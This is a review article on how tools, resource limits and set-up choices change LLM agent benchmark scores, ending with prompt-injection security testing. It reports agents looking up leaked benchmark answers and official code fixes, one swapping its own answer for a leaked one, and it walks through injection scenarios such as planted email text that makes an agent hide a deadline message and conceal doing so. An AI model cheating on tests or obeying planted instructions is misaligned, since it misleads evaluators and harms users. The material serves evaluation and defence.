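Search helps a lot when the answer is on a web page and the model doesn't know it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models French trivia questions and a search tool. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 47% to 79%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 51% to 63%. The older Llama model may have been worse at writing search queries.

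Search is also well suited to questions about the rules for shipping dangerous goods, since the right entry in a published list answers them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised the scores of three commercial models on such lookups by an average of 25 points, but it also made answers far more expensive. GPT-5.4 Mini gained the most, at 45 times the original cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 5.6 points at 538 times the cost. A short answer from memory uses very few tokens, so reading even a few web pages multiplies the cost.

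Search helps stronger models less on questions that call for expert knowledge. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested five leading models on questions from many academic disciplines and found that search added between 1.5 and 5.2 points. Among these five, the weakest and the strongest gained the most, but with so few models this pattern could easily be chance.

Search can also make answers worse. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics about pay, health and personality. Their estimates with search beat their estimates without it in only 39.8% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet's typical error more than doubled with search. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this test, seemed to improve, but not by a statistically significant amount. A model can make its estimate worse by replacing it with a figure for the wrong year or group of people. The experiment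 was small, with 25 questions from each dataset.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found a similar effect on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Turning search on lowered accuracy when the researchers used the models through the programming interface. The result was different in the chat product, which was more accurate than the programming interface when both had search on (84.4% against 80.6%).

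That difference is a reason for caution about many of these comparisons, because each company supplies its own search engine, page reader and instructions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) points out that a test using the companies' own tools compares products, not models alone. In that study, three of the models answered in one step without search. With search, they needed a second step to turn the free-text answer into a multiple-choice one. Comparing the same model with and without search can therefore measure more than the effect of search.

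### Search on long engineering tasks

The best comparison with recent models is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which the company Mercor published in November. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task, with the same machine and time limit whether or not they could search. The search tool returned pages only from a stored copy of the web dated 1 October 2026.

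Search made no measurable difference to the average score, which changed by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval, −0.011 to 0.018).

However, the agents used the web in only 13% of the attempts where it was available. If search had improved each of those attempts by 0.1, the average would have risen by only 0.013, well within the interval. So Cole and colleagues ran a second experiment on five of the tasks, telling Opus and Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. This time the agents searched in 79 of 80 attempts. They scored the same as agents with similar instructions and no web access, with an interval of 0.035 either way. A modest benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely on these tasks.

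In the records of the attempts, agents often named the right method before they searched, which may explain this result. Of 180 ideas from the web used in finished work, 132 also appeared in the same model's attempts without search. Search was most useful for small facts. One agent had already planned a faster program for a graphics processor but didn't know the exact form of an instruction. It looked this up and had a faster working version nine minutes later.

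The choice of tasks and the rules also limited how much search could help. The organisers accepted a task only if it would still need a lot of engineering after an agent had adapted the published methods, and agents could not download code, data or software packages. Search would presumably help more when a suitable package already exists. But when the hard part is adapting a known method, a good machine and enough time seem to matter more than web access.

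### How much the model already knew

Tests of search usually use questions about obscure facts. In 2025, OpenAI researchers released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. It seems well suited to measuring what search adds, since few people would expect a model to know the answers already.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that models often knew the answers to BrowseComp questions, or could at least guess them, without any tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and gained 28.5 points with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points. A leaderboard that gives only the final scores would not show how much each model gained from tools.

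The researchers then let agents search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the answer. The average score for six models fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without any tools. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses and go wrong when they can't. Consistent with this, they also found that more than half of the agents' queries started from the agents' own ideas rather than from something they had read. But a low score here is not always a fault, because an agent that guessed correctly and found no supporting evidence would be right to doubt its guess. The remaining documents also included many that the collection's makers had chosen because they were misleading.

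One experiment measured search without help from memory by using 335 new questions that depended on events of the previous 90 days and left out widely reported news. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, a page reader and a Python sandbox, 11 models scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4). Nearly all of each score must have come from the tools.

The same models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, where they had scored 51% to 77%. The new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who searched by hand solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. How much search adds to a model therefore depends heavily on how recent the facts are, and it supplies almost everything in an answer about an event like last week's earthquake.

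### Better and worse search over the same documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares search engines on the same fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, built for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. People checked that the collection held the evidence for every answer. The researchers also added documents that looked relevant but weren't.

The researchers then tested each model with two search engines in turn. One was BM25, a long-established method that matches the words in a query, and the other was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. They also gave two of the models all the evidence, which shows what perfect search would achieve.

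| Model | Word matching | Matching by meaning | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | not tested |

Better search helped every model. GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches with the better engine, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. The last column, which is the most informative, shows that GPT-4.1 could answer almost every question once it had the right documents, so its difficulty was in finding them. With those documents, even Qwen3-32B, which did very poorly as a search agent, got five questions in six right.

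Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search, did no better on these questions than Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. Both searched fewer than two times per question, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5 and o3. Searching more seems to help. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model, from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24, and its score with the better engine rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. Training small models for this work is still hard. *CAFE* (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters in several stages, and its share of exactly correct answers on the same questions rose from 4.4% to only 7.7%.

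Larger models have improved much faster. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.8% in 2025 with the better engine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% in 2026 with the same engine and collection, according to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

How the harness handles search results can also matter. A search engine finds relevant text more easily if it compares long passages, but long passages fill up the prompt. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens but returns only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can then request the text around a snippet. In tests with three models and three collections, the largest of which had 553 million documents, this harness was more accurate than two others every time. However, the test on the largest collection had only 57 questions, so each question was worth almost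 two percentage points.

### Files, code and search separately

Some agents don't need a search engine. Li and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the BrowseComp-Plus documents as ordinary files, using the shell commands programmers use to search code. Its score rose from 69.0% with the search engine to 80.0%, and the total cost of the test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The harness also changed, from a simple search loop to Claude Code, which may account for part of the gain.

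A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the tools. GPT-5.4 nano answered 100 of the questions in three ways:

| Tools | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that matches by meaning | 45% | 5.0 cents |
| Reading files and searching them for text | 61% | 3.6 cents |
| Full shell | 73% | 10.2 cents |

Access to the files added 16 points over the search engine, and the ability to combine commands and write short scripts added another 12, at almost three times the cost. With the full shell, the agent found fewer of the documents that contained the answer, but it did better because it could go through the ones it had found, check an exact name or date, and use what it learned in the next search.

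This approach works only while the collection is fairly small. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and the number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 attempts ran out of turns. A company could let an agent search a few thousand contracts this way, but searching the web requires an index.

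Few other studies test search, files and code separately. A typical published result compares a model without tools to the same model with all of them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's own figures for a test of 2,500 expert questions, lists 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with search, page fetching and code execution together. The 7.9-point gain could have come from any of the three. The harness blocked websites known to discuss the test, because an agent with search might otherwise find the answers.

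The other weakness of this evidence is that most of the experiments used models that companies had replaced by late 2026. OWE-Bench is the main exception. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because newer models know more and should need search less often for established facts, but they are also much better at using tools. With newer models, the losses in LLM-in-Sandbox may well have disappeared. Some of the gains may have too, since GPT-5 with a machine scored 97.9% on that paper's mathematics problems, which left almost no room for improvement.

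### Dictionaries and grammars

Reference works should matter most for languages with little text online. The best-known experiment used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. According to *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book into the prompt of a version of Google's Gemini in 2024 and asked it to translate. Their materials also included a dictionary and example sentences.

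*Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews this work and what followed. Hus and Anastasopoulos tried the method on 16 languages in 2024. With a full grammar and dictionary entries, translations into English from Kalamang, Chuvash and Dogri scored roughly 25 to 55 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The review calls the results almost usable. That is a real achievement for a language the model has hardly seen, but such translations are not reliable enough for something like a medical form.

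Translating into English is also easier than translating into Kalamang, because the model already writes good English and can make a fluent sentence from a few words it recognises. To write Kalamang, it has to get every ending right.

It is less clear which part of the material helps. The evidence for dictionaries is more straightforward. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) cites 2024 work in which a bilingual dictionary in the prompt helped models translate words they had not seen. Grammar books are more disputed. In 2025, Aycock and colleagues and Marmonier and colleagues separately questioned whether models understand the explanations in them. A grammar book also contains many example sentences with translations, so a model could get a good translation score by copying patterns from those and ignoring the rules.

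These experiments put the reference material in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about how an agent performs when it has to look things up itself. Such an agent could choose the wrong entry or miss the relevant rule. A useful experiment would give one model the same dictionary and grammar in three ways (in the prompt, as files, and through a search tool) and compare the translations.

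## Experiments on how the set-up changes test scores

Experiments that add or remove a tool are fair only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. When two companies publish scores for the same test, their set-ups usually differ. Their agents may differ in memory, time limits and internet access, and any of these can change a score by more than the gap between adjacent entries on a leaderboard. Differences between scores are again given in percentage points.

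### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic found the problem while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task version of the shell test. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, explains the cause and describes the experiment that followed.

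Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it guarantees to a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended a single figure for each task, and Anthropic's system used that figure for both settings. If an agent's memory use briefly exceeded the figure, as often happens during tests and installations, the system killed the container and the agent failed the task. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

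Anthropic then ran the whole test under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports figures for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success, compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Just under 2 points higher, within chance |
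| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented errors. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by less than two, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution.

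Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by 1.6 points. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than half of the gain would have had another cause. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. Under a generous limit, installing the packages works too. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little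 memory, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of a powerful machine. Both are reasonable things to test, but readers can't tell from a single score which one the test measured.

Anthropic doesn't name the model and gives only the changes in score, not the scores. It found the same pattern in its other models, although the size of the effect varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software-repair tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and success was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts.

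The company recommends that test makers set the guaranteed amount and the limit separately. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard. The standard is sensible, but an experiment with too few attempts to detect a real difference can also meet it. Some of the rise of nearly two points may well be real.

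### Time limits and faulty tasks

A time limit can distort scores more than a memory limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share varied by harness, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

They then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness that Terminal-Bench supplies. The extra time closed most of that gap and cut GPT-5.4 mini's from 30 points to 5, which means the gaps came mostly from differences in speed rather than ability.

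The tasks can also be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and presented the audit at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used AI agents to collect bug reports and past attempts, rerun the reference solutions and propose repairs for the human maintainers to review. They found defects in 28 tasks, even though people had reviewed the tasks and tried to find ways to cheat on them before release. In 16 of the 28, the instructions were inconsistent with the program that marked the work. Eight had a problem with the environment, such as too little memory, and 12 had broken because something outside the test had changed. Some had more than one defect.

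The maintainers released the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one, which requires a program that works in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the marking. Other repairs lowered scores. In a document-formatting task, the marking program had accepted wrong answers because a fault left it without the right material to compare against. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the maintainers fixed this.

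The ranking was therefore much more reliable than the scores. Anyone who compares an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on 2.1 could easily mistake the effect of repairs to the test for an improvement in the models.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, applied several of these lessons. Following Anthropic's method, the maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two whose solutions had become public. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

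According to Terminal-Bench, the version number now also shows which old results are still usable. If the first number changes, testers must run their agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old work, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

One drawback of generous limits is that agents no longer lose points for being slow or wasteful. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A customer would want to see the time and cost next to the score.

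### Pages and packages that change

A test that uses the internet can become harder or easier without anyone editing it. The 12 broken tasks in the audit depended on software packages, public services or web pages that had changed since the test's release, so even the reference solutions no longer worked. The maintainers removed these dependencies where they could and otherwise tied the task to a fixed version.

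Tests of web search have the same weakness. Chen (2026) points out that the difficulty of these tests can change a lot as people add, edit and remove pages, and that commercial search services don't disclose how they choose results. A fixed document collection avoids both problems. For other kinds of task, rerunning the reference solution before each evaluation will catch many of the failures.

### Answers found online

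An agent with internet access may also find the answers to the test online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) made the first careful measurement of this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They gave three search agents from Perplexity the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and found that, for about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one recorded case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy and submitted that instead.

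Questions with leaked answers might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak had added only about half a point to the score on the whole exam. But Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaked answers. Scores also fell when they limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, although some of the newer pages may have contained useful information rather than answers.

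The leak also affected some products less than others. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Older tests have had more time to spread online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open research agent from Alibaba on six medical tests. The agent retrieved the answers to about 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to between 1% and 8% of the questions on each of the other five tests.

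Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where its searches turned up no sign of a benchmark, but those questions may just be harder. Their detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points. Comparing scores the same way on MedQA, an American medical test, would suggest that leaks lowered the score.

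Finding an answer also doesn't help if the model can already answer the question correctly without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

In software tests, the answer is often the fix that the project's programmers made years ago. In late 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, searched its old records for agents that had looked up answers and found few cases. Of five models tested on SWE-bench Verified, only OpenAI's o3 had used a newer version of the code to solve a task, in 2 of 498 tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, CAISI found four cases in which an agent used a solution from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It warned that its search could have missed others.

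A year later, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked 439 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, and found that the agent had fetched the official fix in 312 of them (71%). Claude models did so in only 4 of 445 attempts. With web access, the test would therefore have favoured the models that looked up the answer.

Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This gap doesn't measure the effect of cheating, because the agents chose when to search and the two groups may have contained different tasks. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs.

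*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison. It tested five pairings of model and harness on tasks from public game projects, once with an open network and once without. The four pairings that retrieved the original code all scored higher with the network open. There were only 23 of these tasks, so each was worth more than four points, and luck may account for some of the difference.

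### Closing the network

The simplest remedy is to block all network access except the connection to the model. The block has to be technical, because telling agents to stay offline may not be enough. Liu and Han first put this rule in the prompt, then enforced it at the network level after they saw how often agents looked up the repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed tests in which agents fix security flaws and found that none enforced isolation at the network level.

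CAISI left the network open so that agents could install packages, whereas Liu and Han used a package mirror. A mirror used for a test should leave out versions of the software released after the fix, since they contain the answer.

Blocking the network can also break a harness. OpenCode, an open-source harness, downloads its file-search program on first use, so its search tools failed offline until Liu and Han preinstalled the program. A tester who missed this would have blamed the model or the harness for a fault in the set-up.

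Answers can also leak from the machine itself. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents write software documentation. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the original code change online, even though the researchers had disguised the projects' names. Another 6% copied from other agents' work, which they could reach because the agents shared a host. In the final version, every attempt runs in a new container with network access only to the model provider.

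However, a sealed test is less like real work, where a programmer would be glad for an agent to look things up. As a compromise, *BeyondSWE* (2026) lets its agents search the web but uses a blocklist to stop them from opening the project they are repairing. This keeps most of the value of search, but it can't block copies of the answer that nobody knows about. Limiting search to trusted sources isn't always safe either. The search company Valyu's research agent found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on another medical test, whose questions came from the research database the agent appears to search.

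### Two agents, two points apart

Suppose one company reports that agent A passes 62% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource limit, and another reports that agent B passes 60% under strict limits. If B gained as much from extra memory as Anthropic's model did, it would score about 66% on A's machine and lead by four points. But the effect varies between models, so B's gain could be anywhere from zero to more than six points, and someone would have to run B again without the limits to measure it.

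Before calling either agent better, a reader would need to know the following:

- Both companies must have used the same version of the test, with the same repairs.
- The machines should match in processor capacity, guaranteed memory and the limit at which the system kills a container. The time limit should match too, and so should the speed of the model's servers if agents often run out of time. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, but it hasn't measured the effect.
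- Crashes need the same treatment. If 6 of 100 attempts crash and 57 pass, the score is 57% with the crashes counted as failures and 60.6% with them left out. That choice alone is worth more than two points.
- The harness and its settings may explain the gap. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in two other harnesses, apparently in part because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. If A and B use different harnesses, the result says little about which model is better.
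- The companies should state which sites the agents could reach, and whether anyone checked the records for copied answers. CAISI encourages testers to publish how they carried out that check.
- Each agent needs several runs. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged set-up spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Even with everything matched, a two-point difference would be hard to confirm, because on 89 tasks it amounts to fewer than two tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks, with one run each, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. They also found that a single run can mislead. When they ran one DeepSeek model in three harnesses, the first-run scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, one harness fell 3.4 points behind another, a gap that would have passed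 the usual statistical test if they had stopped there.

Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead below three points until both set-ups are documented and matched. This is a useful rule of thumb, though probably too lenient for single runs. A customer who can't get these details should treat A and B as tied and choose on price, speed or a trial on their own work.

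## Tests with hostile web pages and tool results

Security tests measure how an agent behaves when someone has tampered with what it reads, which tests of coding and research ability mostly leave out. Testers plant prompt injections in emails, web pages and tool results, and count how often the agent obeys them instead of its user.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The prompt reaches the model as one stream of text. Labels show which parts came from the user, the developer and the tools, but the labels are part of the same stream, and how reliably a model follows them depends on its training.

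Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, points out that language models have no such separation and that persistent attackers have consistently got past attempts to add one.

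Suppose the page with the solar table also has a comments section, where a solar panel maker has asked AI assistants to mention its products. The user wanted a growth rate, so the agent should ignore the comment. An agent that follows the comment instead will add an advertisement to its answer.

But the agent can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. The same page might tell readers to convert the older figures before comparing them with newer ones, and an agent that ignored this would get the growth rate wrong. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and it can judge wrongly.

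### The three conditions for harm

An unwanted advertisement is only a nuisance. Serious harm usually requires three things together: the agent reads content that an outsider can write, it has access to something private or valuable, and it can send data out or take an action. Consider an assistant that reads a company's incoming email, can open its contracts and can send messages:

| Change to the assistant | Worst likely result of planted text |
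|---|---|
| None | It sends a contract to a stranger |
| It reads only files that staff wrote | An outsider has no obvious way to plant anything |
| It can't open contracts or anything else of value | It sends a silly message with no secrets in it |
| It can't send or change anything, only show its user a summary | The summary misleads the user, but the contracts stay private |

The same agent can be safe for one task and risky for the next. In the solar task, the agent reads outside pages and may have an open network, but the sandbox contains no private data, so the worst result is a bad chart. If the user then uploads a confidential business plan to compare with the statistics, all three conditions are met.

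Removing a condition completely is harder than it looks in the table, because staff paste outsiders' text into their own files, and a search query can carry private data out just as an email can. Egress rules and credential vaults help, but they don't stop an agent with permission to pay invoices from paying the wrong one.

The conditions also don't have to hold at the same time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let text from an untrusted source into the app's long-term memory. The app then leaked the user's later conversations, so checking one session at a time would have missed the danger.

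### How AgentDojo measures attacks

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, gave researchers a standard test. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, as well as a bank, a travel booking service and a team chat. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

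In one possible combination, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. The tester puts the attacker's text in one of the emails, where a stranger's words would naturally appear, and runs the agent. A program then checks the simulated accounts. The user's task succeeds if the summary reached the team leader, and the attack succeeds if the calendar was sent out. Because the program doesn't rely on the agent's reply, an agent can't pass by saying that it behaved well.

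Both scores are necessary. An agent that refuses to open any email would never fall for an attack, but nobody would want it.

AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when given it as a direct request. Suppose an agent achieves 50% of these goals when asked directly and 20% when the request comes from planted text. The attack then worked on about 40% of the goals the agent could achieve, so the 20% figure alone can make a weak agent look safer than it is.

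Debenedetti and colleagues described their attacks and defences as relatively simple, and their tasks contained only text. A newer test, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and some of its outside text contains helpful instructions that the agent should follow. According to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both tests, this design shows whether a defence can block attacks and still let the agent finish realistic work.

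### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan pays members of the public to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which participants could attack an agent by talking to it directly. In one example, a user got an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which attackers could attack only by planting text in outside material. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025 for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered office and shopping tools, software projects, and screens that the agent operated with a mouse and keyboard.

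In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. If this works, the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent.

An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

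These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attempts in which the agent also concealed what it did. Harmful actions matter even without concealment, since a user whose agent deletes the wrong files loses them even if the agent reports it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and just over half of those also passed the check on the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

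The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and ask for a judgement only if it seemed promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts for judgement, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 3.2% figure includes the many practice attempts they did not submit.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks developed on weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is.

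### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 1% rate and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After ten attempts it is already 9.6%.

Independence is one extreme. At the other, an attack might work every time in 1% of situations and never in the rest, so repeating it in the same situation would leave the success rate at 1%. Real agents fall somewhere between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula for independent attempts gives 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Repeated attempts helped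 the attackers a great deal, but some scenarios took more attempts to break than independence would suggest.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would succeed once, on average, if sent to 1,000 people whose agents read their email.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models.

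| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The first three columns of figures are Gray Swan's results, and the last comes from applying the formula to the single-attempt rate. Because that rate is rounded, the last column is approximate, especially for Fable 5.1.

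Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 against the same attacks. But the scores partly reflect the product around the model, because in some scenarios a filter for cybersecurity risks passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The test also left out Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, so customers who have them may be safer than the table suggests.

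A more serious limitation is that nobody had developed these attacks against these three models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target, because targeted models usually score worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker can practise on Fable 5.1 for as long as they like.

The benchmark also changes. The Decoder reports that in an earlier version, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% of the time against Fable 5. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates rose to 4.8% and 6.5%. The filter that switches models was also new to the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. Still, comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the old 2.0% for Opus 5 would greatly understate the improvement.

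Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1's failures also came mostly from operating graphical screens. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 worked directly through chat, but more worked through tools and outside content.

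Anthropic reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web browsing scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence).

All of these figures are for models that have since been replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its system card has a separate section on prompt injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics of a review. Customers should check the card for the exact model they plan to use, since a new version can be better or worse at resisting prompt injection.

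### Training and screening

The first defence is to train the model to resist attacks. This adds no step to a task, and the differences between models suggest it works. General ability alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the link could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

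Training could make a model so suspicious that it ignores instructions it needs, such as the conversion note on the statistics page. This would improve its score on a test that counts only successful attacks.

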